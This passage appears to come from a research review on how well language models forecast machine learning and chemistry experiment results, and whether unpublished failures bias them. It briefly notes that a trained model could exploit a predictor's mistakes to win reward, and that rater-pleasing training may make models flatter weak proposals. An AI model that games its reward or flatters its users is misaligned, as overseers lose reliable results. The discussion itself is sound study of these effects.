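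Missing failures could also have contributed to the fall in scores at Stanford. Many people have tried prompting tricks that didn't work and never reported them, so Claude may have proposed some of them again. But developers also train chat models to give answers that people rate highly, and the raters judge a proposal by how it reads because they don't run the experiment first. That would explain high scores before the experiments and ordinary ones afterwards, even if the model had been trained on reports of every failure. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing ideas from the same model before and after this stage of training. Both versions would have been trained on the same papers, so missing failures could not explain a difference in how far their scores fell.

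Training to please also plausibly explains why models approved weak proposals when Ho and colleagues tested them with *SoundnessBench*. Bao and colleagues saw something similar when they asked three models to rate hypotheses that scientists had already rated. The models placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, and asking them to use extreme scores barely changed this.

The weakness on approaches may have a different cause, which is that the models in *IdeaTaste* could search the literature and revise their drafts but could not run experiments. Researchers usually arrive at a published approach after trying several others, as the student with six ideas did. A record of what others had tried might have replaced some of this trial and error, so missing failures may matter more here than in the other cases. No one has tested this by giving the models such a record.

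Four of Kanke's six models overestimated their chances of passing the tests they had set themselves, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated theirs. If missing failures made models generally too optimistic, all six should have overestimated, since they presumably learned from much the same papers. The two that underestimated had set themselves the easiest tests, which they passed about half the time, while the other four passed between 20% and 38% of theirs. Forecasts that stay too close to the middle would produce this pattern without any general bias towards success, because they would be too high for hard tests and too low for easy ones.

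## Predicting the effect of 288 changes to machine learning code

Kanke's thresholds record whether a result passed, but not by how much. Bansal and colleagues instead asked models to predict the score a program would reach after a specific change to its code. They then ran every change, good or bad, so almost no results are missing from their collection. They left out only 19 of the 288 ideas, either because the run failed or because a model gave no usable prediction.

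### Eight tasks and twelve ideas at a time

The eight tasks come from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions sorted by difficulty. All eight are in the easiest group, where an experienced engineer needs less than two hours to write a sensible solution. In three tasks, a program identifies the author of a passage of horror fiction, the breed of a dog or the species of a leaf. In three others, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, whether a request for a free pizza succeeded, or which of two classes a row of artificial data belongs to. In the last two, it predicts New York taxi fares or cleans up scans of stained documents.

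For each of the eight tasks, Bansal and colleagues started from a working program that scored near the middle of the competition's old leaderboard, so a change could either raise or lower the score. A model proposed four changes to this program, then coded and ran each one. It then proposed two more changes to each of the four new programs, making a tree of 12 ideas. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each produced one tree per task, for a total of 8 × 3 × 12 = 288 ideas.

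The researchers asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it. A harmful idea still had to be one that a competent researcher might propose in good faith, which ruled out deliberate bugs and absurd settings. The proposal also had to give a supporter's reasons for the change, without hinting at the expected result.

A change of 0.01 matters much more for a score between 0 and 1 than for an error in dollars. To put the tasks on one scale, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of all the real changes on the same task. They also reversed the sign wherever a lower score is better, so +1σ is always an improvement of one standard deviation.

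Five models then predicted the results. Three of them had proposed the ideas, and the other two were Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3. Each model received the task, the program's full code and current score, the proposal, and the exact lines of code that would change.

### A change meant to hurt

One of the dog-breed programs uses an existing neural network to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers. It fits a simple classifier to these numbers, copies the classifier's coefficients into the last layer of a neural network as starting values, and trains that network further. GPT-6 Astra was asked for a change that would lower the score, and proposed reducing the classifier's setting C from 0.3 to 0.03. A smaller C penalises large coefficients more heavily, so the network would start from smaller values. Astra wrote, as the motive for the change, that a heavier penalty suits a problem with many overlapping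 features and few labelled photographs of each breed.

Opus 5.5 predicted a loss of 1.29σ and Kimi K3 a loss of 0.17σ, but the actual result was a gain of 1.00σ. Astra had supplied a reason to make a bad idea look respectable, and that reason may have been correct, though the researchers ran the change only once.

The paper gives one example from each task, and these five show the range:

| Task | Change | Requested effect | Real change | Opus 5.5 predicted | Kimi K3 predicted |
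|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests | Add a column showing whether the giver's name is known | Improve | +2.75σ | +2.96σ | −0.54σ |
| Taxi fares | Add distances to the three airports | Improve | +0.43σ | +0.18σ | +0.36σ |
| Stained documents | Give more weight to errors on inked areas | Worsen | +0.09σ | −0.19σ | +0.11σ |
| Horror authors | Remove common words such as "the" | Worsen | −0.26σ | −0.34σ | −0.05σ |
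| Leaves | Train towards slightly less certain answers | Worsen | −1.16σ | −0.31σ | +0.02σ |

Ideas often failed to have the intended effect. When the researchers asked for an improvement, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score, as did 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. When they asked for a worse score, 15% of Fable's ideas, 15% of Astra's and 27% of Kimi's raised it anyway. Each percentage is based on 48 ideas, so Fable's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between Astra and Kimi could be.

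### How good the predictions were

Opus 5.5 had the highest R², about 0.5, meaning that a straight-line fit to its predicted changes explained about half of the variance in the real changes.

| Model | R² | Direction predicted correctly | Estimated share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
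| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column uses R² to estimate how much a laboratory would gain by running only the idea that a model ranks highest. If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, that idea's expected gain over the average idea is √R² times that of the best idea. The best of 12 ideas is expected to lie about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, so the idea Opus ranks highest would lie about 1.1 above it and Kimi's about 0.6. The real results do not fit the normal distribution very well, because most changes had little effect and a few had a large one. The gain in practice therefore depends on whether a model identifies those few.

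Accuracy in predicting direction also needs a baseline. The reported percentages imply that about 43% of all the ideas raised the score, so someone who always predicted a lower score would have been right about 57% of the time. Someone who knew only whether the researchers had asked for a good or a bad idea, and predicted that each idea would have its intended effect, would have been right about 74% of the time. The models were not told which kind had been requested, although they may have been able to guess it from the proposals. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored slightly below 74%. Opus 5.5 scored eight points above it, so it probably recognised a fair number of ideas that would not have the intended effect.

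Many errors in predicting direction involved changes with effects smaller than 0.25σ, where the sign may depend on how the data was split. Every model did better when the researchers excluded these changes.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but only 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on the artificial data to 0.02 on leaves. With about 34 ideas per task, one idea with a large effect can shift these figures a lot, and the pizza example in the table is such an idea. If the average effect on that task was near zero, this idea accounts for roughly a fifth of the task's variance. According to the notes to the *Pizza Request Dataset*, the giver's name is the username of the person who fulfilled the request. If the name is known, somebody sent the pizza, so the new column seems to reveal the answer the program is supposed to predict.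 Opus predicted that the column would help enormously, and Kimi did not. Recognizing this is a useful skill, but a different one from knowing which training methods work.

More reasoning helped the stronger models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, while Kimi and GLM hardly changed. The three stronger models also did worse when they saw the idea without the code, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. Extra reasoning cannot give a model the results of failed experiments it never read about, so some of the error at the lower settings had a cause other than missing failed experiments. Researchers have found separately that records of past experiments can improve predictions further.

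### Whether models underestimate changes

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. They fitted a line to the predicted changes against the real ones, for which a perfect predictor would have a slope of 1. Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61 and Kimi K3 only 0.21. For ideas that really gained 2σ, Opus predicted a gain of about 1.2σ on average and Kimi about 0.5σ.

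But a forecaster whose predictions are right on average will also have a slope below 1 in this fit, unless every prediction is perfect. Suppose that adding a second model to a program gains 2 points half of the time, removing a feature loses 2 points half of the time, and both otherwise do nothing. A forecaster who can't tell which changes will matter should predict +1 for every addition and −1 for every removal. These predictions are right on average, but whenever a change does matter, its effect is twice as large as predicted. The slope is 0.5, so the forecaster appears to underestimate changes by half.

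R² is also 0.5 in this example, and the match is no accident. If P is the predicted change and A the actual one, the two possible lines have these slopes:

predictions fitted to outcomes: b = cov(P, A) / var(A)

outcomes fitted to predictions: c = cov(P, A) / var(P)

The product of the two slopes is cov(P, A)² / (var(P) · var(A)), which is R², so the second slope is c = R² / b. This is how much the real change rises, on average, for each extra σ the model predicts. For a well-calibrated predictor c is 1, so b must equal R². The paper's fit should therefore be compared with a slope of R² for each model, not a slope of 1.

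| Model | Slope b in the paper | Slope b if well calibrated (equal to R²) | Real change per 1σ predicted (calculated from the paper's figures, R² / b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.62σ |

By this measure, the models' predictions were too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change 1σ larger, the real change was only about 0.80σ larger on average. For Kimi K3, it was about 0.62σ larger. The usual formula gives these slopes 95% margins of error of roughly 0.1 for Opus and 0.2 for Kimi. With margins calculated this way, all five models' slopes would be below 1, but the formula treats the ideas as independent, and a few extreme results could shift the slopes.

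The two findings are compatible because they use different standards. Opus's predictions varied about 87% as much as the real changes. That is too little if the predictions are expected to match the real changes perfectly, but too much for a predictor with an R² of 0.49, whose predictions should vary only 70% as much to account for its uncertainty.

*The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (Mincer and Zarnowitz, 1969) addressed the same problem in economics by regressing outcomes on forecasts, because a forecast is available before the outcome. It also showed that forecasts which are unbiased and make full use of the available information will underestimate changes. A laboratory choosing experiments likewise has a prediction and wants to know what result to expect. It could multiply Opus's predictions by 0.8, which would make them more accurate on average in tests like these without changing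 how the ideas rank.

Random variation in a single training run adds noise to the measured change. If this noise is unrelated to the prediction, it lowers R² and the paper's slope but does not systematically change the second slope, c. The noise could therefore make the models look more timid than they are, but it would not explain the exaggeration.

Bansal and colleagues contrast their result with social science, where models predict effects that are too large. They cite the published version of Hewitt and colleagues' study of survey experiments, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), which reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effect sizes. When the slope is calculated in the other direction, the contrast between the two fields looks much weaker. *Forecasting Social Science*, which analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects,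 found that human forecasters also overestimated treatment effects on average.

### Optimism and the wording of the prompt

A model that overestimates both gains and losses exaggerates without being optimistic. Lee's argument about missing failures implies optimism specifically, meaning that models will predict better results than the ideas produce. The intercept of the paper's fit, which is the average prediction for an idea that changes nothing, was close to zero for every model. A simple kind of optimism, in which a model adds the same amount to its prediction for every idea, would have raised the intercept.

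A model with an intercept of exactly zero can still be too optimistic on average, because its average prediction is its slope times the average real change in score. If the average idea had lowered the score by 0.20σ, Opus 5.5 would have predicted an average loss of 0.12σ and Kimi K3 a loss of 0.04σ. Both predictions would have been too optimistic, whereas they would have been too pessimistic if the average idea had raised the score. The paper does not give the average change, but anyone could calculate it from the data the researchers released.

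They also tested whether models favour their own ideas. For each idea, they measured how far a model's prediction lay above its own fitted line and compared this with the same measure for the other four models. Models rated their own ideas higher by only 0.01σ, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to +0.08σ. This is good evidence against favouritism of any practical size. But the comparison removes each model's general optimism by design, and it would not detect an error shared by all five models, which training on the same published successes might produce.

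The instructions may also have hidden some of the models' optimism. The prompt said that "Changes sometimes improve the metric, sometimes make it worse, and sometimes do nothing", and asked for honest predictions, "negative outcomes included". It gave no percentage, but a model that overestimates how often changes work could still have lowered its predictions in response, which would mask its bias in the results. Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and context but not this warning, so its effect is unknown.

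If such a warning works, part of the damage from missing failures is easy to repair. A laboratory whose logs show that one change in five helps can put that figure in the prompt. But even a correct figure can do some harm, as when it worsened the models' ranking in Igoe and colleagues' biology test.

The mix of ideas also prevents any test of the natural base rate. The share of ideas that raised the score, 43%, reflects the researchers' decision to ask for harmful changes half of the time. About two thirds of the 144 ideas that models intended as improvements worked, but the starting programs were mediocre and had obvious flaws. The same models would presumably succeed less often with a program that experts had tuned for months. To measure optimism about ordinary research, someone would have to use only ideas that their proposers believed in, apply them to strong programs, and compare the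 average prediction with the average result, both with and without a warning about failure.

### Small tasks with public solutions

The researchers ran each idea once, so the highest achievable R² is unknown. If a fifth of the variance in the results were random, a perfect predictor would reach only 0.8, and Opus's 0.49 would be about 61% of that maximum.

A side experiment provides a partial check on the noise. Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 both coded a separate set of ideas, their own and each other's, on three of the tasks. For 58 of the 66 ideas, the two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other, and 25 pairs had identical scores. Most of these results therefore do not depend on which model writes the code. The exceptions included open-ended ideas, such as adding unspecified data, and a run in which the model set its own time limit and fell back on a trivial answer. But the identical scores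 also suggest that the two programs used the same random seed, which the dog-breed code fixes, so both scores could still change with a different seed.

The experiments were also small. Each program ran for at most 15 minutes on ordinary processors or a single graphics processor, and each idea was one isolated change. A wrong prediction therefore wastes at most 15 minutes. Predictions would save far more time if they worked for training large language models, where a run can take weeks, but these tasks provide little evidence that they would. Agents that choose their own experiments also build on earlier changes over many steps, so their predictions have to stay accurate as the changes accumulate.

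By February 2026, the leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench* credited one agent with medals on about 91% of the tasks in the easiest group. People have published solutions to these competitions for years, and models may have read them. Chan and colleagues looked for signs that this had helped GPT-4o and found no link between its familiarity with a competition and its score. When they rewrote the descriptions to disguise the competitions, its share of medals changed only from 8.5% to 8.4%. They offered no assurance about later models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) later compared an agent's code with 1,350 public solutions to 30 Kaggle tasks, and none of the 924,750 pairs was similar enough to suggest copying.

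These checks concern agents that write solutions, and a model that only predicts results needs to have memorized much less. It could forecast that airport distances will improve taxi fare predictions if its training data included a report that they helped someone. Kaggle forums may also describe failures more candidly than research papers do, in which case these eight tasks are among those where missing failures should hurt a model least. Bansal and colleagues could test whether the models rely on memorized results by repeating their predictions on competitions that opened after the models' training data ended.

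## Giving models the records of past experiments

In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, the models could read a program's code but not the results of earlier attempts to improve it, which a laboratory usually has in its logs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied forecasts of clinical trials, measured how much these results help. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, they ran 2,653 experiments on language models, then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of some of them, with or without the records of others. Each record gives the setting, the change tried and the measured outcome, whether good or bad.

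### Nine sets of experiments

Six of the nine sets concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. These six use small models, with roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. Five use ordinary language models, which write one token after another, and the sixth uses a diffusion model. Two other sets concern further training of larger models in mathematics and programming, and the last concerns how fast a finished model can produce text. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors, which would cost about $516,000 at the $3 an hour that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper.

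Every experiment in a set changes the same starting recipe, and its gain is the improvement over that recipe. Opus received a description of the setting, the recipe and the exact change, and estimated the gain as a single number. It made these estimates with no records, with records from the same setting, or with records only from other settings.

Wang and colleagues gave the same records to two simple statistical methods. The nearest-neighbour method finds the past changes most similar to the new one and predicts the median of their gains. Ridge regression predicts the gain from a weighted sum of the change's features, keeping the weights small so that a few odd results don't distort the prediction.

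### Rank correlation and regret

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the changes with the real one. If d is the difference between a change's predicted and real rank, and n is the number of changes, then without ties it equals

1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n · (n² − 1))

Suppose a laboratory has five ideas, and two forecasters rank them before anyone runs them:

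| Idea | Real gain | Real rank | Ann's rank | Ben's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New learning-rate schedule | +3.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleaner training data | +1.0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wider layers | +0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Larger batches | −1.0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| No weight decay | −2.0 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Each forecaster puts four ideas one place out of order, so both have a rank correlation of 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. But if the laboratory can run only one experiment, Ben's first choice gains 3.0 and Ann's gains 1.0. Regret is the best available gain minus the best gain among the ideas run, so Ann's regret is 2.0 and Ben's is zero. If the laboratory can run two ideas, Ann's regret is also zero. Wang and colleagues calculated regret for choosing 3 ideas out of 16.

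### How much the records helped

Records from the same setting raised Opus's average rank correlation from 0.506 to 0.774, with an improvement in every setting tested:

| Setting | Records supplied | Opus without records | Nearest neighbours | Opus with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small OLMo language model | 320 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion language model | 536 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
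| Programming training | 34 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speed of a finished model | 457 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The improvement was smallest in programming, where Opus had only 34 records, though the settings differ in many other ways. The nearest-neighbour method averaged 0.56 and ridge regression 0.60, so even simple methods with records did better than Opus without them.

Records from other settings helped less. Wang and colleagues tested this on the five ordinary pretraining settings. Opus predicted the effects of 71 changes in one setting from 244 records of the other four. The records excluded those changes and close copies of them. Opus's average rank correlation rose from 0.628 to 0.729. The rise was between 0.06 and 0.15 in each setting, and the 95% interval includes zero for two of the five. The records only slightly improved predictions of how large the effects would be. The average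 error fell from 0.0131 to 0.0122 bits per byte (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and in one setting it grew.

Records from the same setting reduced regret by 58%, and records from other settings reduced it by 52%. The second reduction was small in absolute terms. Choosing three ideas at random missed the best gain by an average of 0.0111 bits per byte, compared with 0.0025 for Opus without records and 0.0012 for Opus with records from other settings. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from what Opus already knew. The records reduced the gap by a further 0.0013. When the researchers repeated a starting recipe with different random seeds, the scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.005, roughly four times that reduction.

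Wang and colleagues also simulated a longer search on the small OLMo model. In each of eight rounds, 16 new ideas arrived, and Opus chose three from all those available and added their results to its records. When Opus started with 244 records from the same setting, its best gain was on average 15.8% higher than when it started with none. With 244 records from other settings, it was 11.6% higher. Both figures are averages of five simulations, given without margins of error. The simulations overlap considerably because all five drew their ideas from the same pool of 231.

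The comparison also leaves out the cost of the starting records. Each simulation offered 128 ideas, so a laboratory that could afford 244 experiments could have tried every idea without predictions. Records save money only if somebody already has them or uses them many times. Once they exist, having Opus score 16 ideas costs about $6.30 by the researchers' estimate, while a typical experiment in the collection costs about $127.

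### Records compared with better models and more reasoning

Wang and colleagues repeated the test on the small OLMo model with 13 language models. Without records, the language models' rank correlations ranged from −0.362, worse than guessing, to 0.621 for Opus 5. With records, they ranged from 0.638 for Mistral-Large-3 to 0.896, so the weakest model with records scored slightly higher than the strongest did without them. At its maximum reasoning setting, however, Opus 5 reached 0.648 without records, slightly above Mistral-Large-3's score with them.

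Mistral's 0.638 is also lower than ridge regression (0.67) and the nearest-neighbour method (0.78) achieved with the same records. A weak language model with good records does better than a strong one without them, but a laboratory with several hundred records from its own setting may not need a weak language model.

Extra reasoning added little. Without records, Opus scored 0.609 at the lowest reasoning setting and 0.648 at the highest. With records, it scored 0.892 at the lowest setting. Opus could not work out by reasoning alone how this recipe responds to changes. This is good evidence that a lack of relevant results limits predictions, at least in this setting, though those results don't have to come from failed experiments.

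### The Muon variant that lost

Records can also make predictions worse. Nanochat, one of the five pretraining settings, already uses the optimizer Muon in its starting recipe, and one experiment there tested a variant of Muon. Most similar changes had helped in the other settings, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. The variant actually made the result worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus predicted that it would be worse by 0.035.

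A change that helps a recipe with a weaker optimizer may do nothing for one that already has a good optimizer, just as the published optimizer gains shrank against a well-tuned baseline. The nearest-neighbour method matches descriptions of changes, so it misses this dependence. Over all the Nanochat changes, its rank correlation was −0.17, and its choices had nearly twice the regret of random ones. The same records from outside Nanochat raised Opus's rank correlation from 0.57 to 0.71. The paper does not give Opus's prediction for the Muon variant with these records, so it is unclear whether they would have misled Opus too in that case.

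The example also shows that a report of a failure would be most useful when the reported successes are misleading. Several reports that Muon helped elsewhere supported the wrong conclusion, and a single report that a similar variant had failed on a recipe that already used Muon might have corrected it.

### Failures, successes or any local results

Wang and colleagues did not test the effect of removing only the failures, and they do not report what share of the records were failures. Successful experiments also provide information about a setting, such as how large gains usually are and which parts of the recipe matter, so the improvement may come from local measurements of any kind. They also do not report the direction of the errors, so the results don't show whether Opus was too optimistic before it saw the records.

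One result hints that failures mattered. In the experiments on a finished model's speed, a change that made the model's text too poor counted as a speed of zero, so a predictor that missed such a case would be wrong by the model's whole speed. With records, Opus's average error fell from 13.2 tokens per second to 1.3, but its regret fell much less, from 3.6 to 2.5. We would expect this if the records mainly helped Opus recognise changes that ruin the text, and helped it less in finding the fastest changes. Wang and colleagues did not break down the errors, so this is only a plausible reading.

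A direct test would cost less than $200 because the experiments are already done. Opus could predict the result of each of the 160 test changes on the small OLMo model three times, once given 100 successes, once given 100 failures, and once given 100 records chosen at random. The number of records has to stay the same because removing failures also shortens the list, which could itself affect the predictions. The 480 predictions would cost about 40 cents each. The test would resemble the one Lee proposed for clinical trials.

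### From predicting results to proposing experiments

Many of the same researchers went on to use such records to improve a model's own proposals. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 300 records of changes to small language models, which cost about $60,000 in computing. Only 114 of the changes (38%) improved on the starting recipe. Complete counts like this are rare, but 38% is not the base rate for ordinary research, because the researchers chose the changes from a reviewed library and spread them evenly over different kinds.

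They gave these records to two models and asked for new proposals, which they then ran. The table shows the average gain for ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte:

| Records supplied | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.9 | +6.5 |
| 100 | −7.6 | −2.0 |
| 150 | −2.1 | −0.6 |
| 200 | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| 300 | +4.0 | +6.2 |

Records helped the weaker model, but GPT-6 Sol did worse with 100 to 200 records than with none. With 300, its average was still no better than with none, although the share of its proposals that did harm fell from 53% to 30%. On diffusion models, 300 records raised its average gain, and none of its proposals did harm. So records that improve predictions do not necessarily improve proposals.

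Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on the records, once on all 300 proposals and once on only the 114 successes. For ordinary language models, the success-only version did worse, with an average gain of −23.0 compared with −12.2. This is weak evidence for the value of failures, because the success-only version had far fewer examples and the other version learned to imitate every proposal, including the bad ones. The entire gap also comes from Nanochat, and the success-only version did better on OLMo models.

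Their main method uses the records less directly. GPT-6 Sol reads the records and predicts the gain of each proposal that Qwen writes, and reinforcement learning trains Qwen to write proposals with high predicted gains. Qwen could learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes. To prevent this, the researchers paused training three times to run some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest and add the results to its records. The trained Qwen reached an average gain of 17.1, well above GPT-6 Sol's.

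In this training, a few new records changed how the predictor rated one type of proposal, which was to alter the amount of text that Nanochat processes before each update. The initial records included no example of this change, and the predictor rated it well even though it was harmful. In a run without new records, the change rose from about 30% to 79% of Qwen's Nanochat proposals. In the main run, the researchers tried it seven times, and it made the model worse in five. The predictor then rated it badly, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

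By contrast, in a comparison run where the researchers chose proposals for testing at random, one proposal replaced part of an OLMo model's attention mechanism and happened to improve that model by 1.43%. The predictor began to favour this change, which eventually made up 53% of the proposals for OLMo models in the final test. The change lowered performance on average in that test.

These cases are closer to a test of failures than anything in the earlier paper, because the failures changed the predictor's rating of the same idea that had failed. But the seven trials arrived with 24 other new records, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the others. The choice of experiments mattered as well as their number. With 200 records in total, the run that tested the highest-rated proposals reached 17.1, compared with 10.8 for the run that tested random ones. The most useful failures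 may therefore be those of ideas that looked promising. A laboratory's unpublished results should include plenty of these, since people seldom spend time on ideas they expect to fail.

### Failed reactions in chemistry

Chemists have studied failures more directly. In 2016, Paul Raccuglia, Alexander Norquist and colleagues used failed reactions to predict which new reactions would produce crystals of vanadium selenites, solids made of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. They started with nearly 4,000 reactions from about a decade of work in Norquist's laboratory at Haverford College, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) reported that the team had to copy the failures from unpublished notes. The team then trained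 a program to separate the conditions that had worked from those that had not.

For the test, the chemists ran reactions with organic ingredients they had not used before. The program's recommendations succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists, ChemistryViews reported. Bisht and colleagues cite this result to support their argument about missing failures. But the test compared the program with people, who also remember their failures, rather than with a program trained without failures. A program of this kind needs some failures in any case, because it cannot learn to tell successes from failures if it sees examples of only one.

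Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, came closer to that comparison. They started with a language model trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents to predict a reaction's product from its ingredients. They then trained two versions of it further on a narrow family of reactions in which a halogen atom, such as bromine, attaches to a ring of carbon atoms. They trained one version by ordinary fine-tuning on successes only. For the other, they used both successes and failures to build a small program that separates good products from bad ones, and rewarded the language model for products the program accepted.

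| Data | Method | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| 22 successes | Fine-tuning | 54.9% |
| 22 successes, 748 failures | Reinforcement learning | 58.6% |
| 220 successes | Fine-tuning | 68.5% |
| 220 successes, 748 failures | Reinforcement learning | 63.2% |

Fine-tuning on only 22 successes did not improve the starting model, but adding 748 failures raised the score by 3.6 points. With 220 successes, adding failures lowered the score by 5.3 points. Failures helped here only when successes were scarce, and even then they helped far less per example than successes did. Adding 198 successes to the original 22 raised the score by 13.6 points.

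Even the 3.6 points may not all come from the failures, because the two versions differ in their training method as well as their data. Toniato and colleagues also generated the 748 failed reactions instead of carrying them out. They moved the halogen to a wrong position on the ring, which works because chemists know the right one. They also tested real screening data, counting a reaction as a failure if it yielded 1% or less of the desired product. The version with failures scored 3.4 points higher on validation data with few successes (64.4% against 61.0%) and 1.4 points higher with many, but it again had extra training.

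### How far chemistry carries over

The chemistry results support the already plausible idea that failures contain information a model can use. They are weaker evidence of how much failures would help in machine learning, where researchers cannot generate them by rule. If one learning-rate schedule works, the alternatives may work too, so somebody has to run them to find out.

A failed reaction is also easier to interpret than a failed change to a training program, because its ingredients, amounts and temperature describe most of what matters, and another chemist can look for the same conditions. The effect of a training change depends on everything else in the recipe, as with the Muon variant. A useful record in machine learning therefore needs the full starting recipe as well as the change, and Wang and colleagues stored both.

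Machine learning has the advantage in other respects. Its experiments leave digital logs, so nobody has to transcribe a decade of notebooks. Doubtful results are also easier to repeat. Bisht and colleagues point out that an attempt to make a new material can take months and produce a result that needs interpretation, while a small training run gives a number within hours. But a result that is easy to reproduce is hardly worth looking up. Records should therefore be most useful for large training runs, and the experiments in these collections are mostly small.

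An archive can include every failed experiment and still cover only a narrow range of conditions. In chemistry, *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (a 2019 study in Nature) looked at 557 reactions run by three Haverford students over three years and found that nearly all of them were run at pH 8. A model trained on these records would learn almost nothing about reactions at other pH levels. Machine learning logs probably have similar gaps, because researchers tend to start from familiar recipes and change the same few settings.

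### Abandoned ideas in version histories

Some dropped ideas survive in the version histories of public code. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected such histories from the code behind NeurIPS papers of 2022 to 2025. A language model read every saved change made before each paper appeared and grouped the changes into research decisions, such as adding a new term to the loss function. About 15,000 papers yielded 599 usable histories with 13,271 decisions. The researchers who wrote the code later abandoned 11.5% of these decisions and replaced another 12.1%, about 3,100 in total.

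Gong and colleagues then had another model turn some of the histories into general advice about research. A small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used this advice to guess the next decision in projects it had not seen, given only the first one to three decisions. A judge model scored each guess from 0 to 4 for its similarity to what the researchers did. The average score was 1.62 with advice drawn from the histories, compared with 1.33 both without advice and with advice drawn only from finished papers.

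The histories evidently contain something that the papers leave out, but it may not be the abandoned ideas. When Gong and colleagues shuffled the decisions within each history before drawing the advice, the score fell to 1.35, barely above the score for finished papers. The shuffled histories still included the abandoned decisions, so most of the benefit seems to depend on the order of the decisions. A guess also earns credit for matching the researchers' next step even if they later abandoned it, so the score measures how well a model follows human habits, which may be good or bad.

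The histories have large gaps in their record of failures. They show that somebody removed a component but usually not how badly it performed, and they omit anything the researchers tried but never saved to the shared code. They also come only from projects that led to a published paper, so projects that failed entirely are absent.

### Who has the records

The largest collections of failed experiments are almost certainly in the private logs of AI companies, which train far more models than they write about. Wang and colleagues produced all 2,653 of their records themselves. A university group would struggle to spend half a million dollars on producing such records, whereas a large laboratory accumulates them through its ordinary work. Wang and colleagues warn that their methods could "concentrate advantages among organizations with large experimental archives".

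The size of this advantage depends on how well records transfer between settings. In the simulated search, records from other settings gave about three quarters of the benefit of records from the same setting (11.6% against 15.8%). If that held generally, one laboratory's logs would be valuable to its competitors, and it would have a good commercial reason to keep them private. But the settings were unusually alike, since all of them involved small language models and the same team ran the experiments and wrote up the records in the same format. When Lin and colleagues left one family of models out of the records and asked for proposals for that family, the records made almost no difference to either GPT-6 Sol or the untrained Qwen. Logs from another laboratory might help even less.

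Some groups do share their work. Marin, an open project that builds language models, publishes its experiments, and Wang and colleagues say they will review their records before releasing them. Raber reported in *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* that the Haverford chemists put their database online after the 2016 study and hoped other scientists would add their own failed reactions. Ten years later, a review of AI in catalysis, *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the lack of published negative results among the field's problems and calls for a change of culture. An online database was evidently not enough to get chemists to share their failures, which they had to write up by hand. Machine learning researchers could share their logs with much less work, but a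 company would still be giving away results that took a great deal of computing to produce.

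## Agents that run their own experiments

The strongest reply to the worry about missing failures is that a research agent can run experiments and log the results itself, even in a laboratory that cannot see anyone else's logs. A model that only makes predictions depends on what it has read, whereas an agent that runs an experiment gets the result whether or not anyone would have published it. If papers have led the agent to overestimate new optimizers, a few failed runs should lower its estimates. After several hundred runs, its log may contain more failures on its own problem than all the published papers do.

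### Eight unpublished problems

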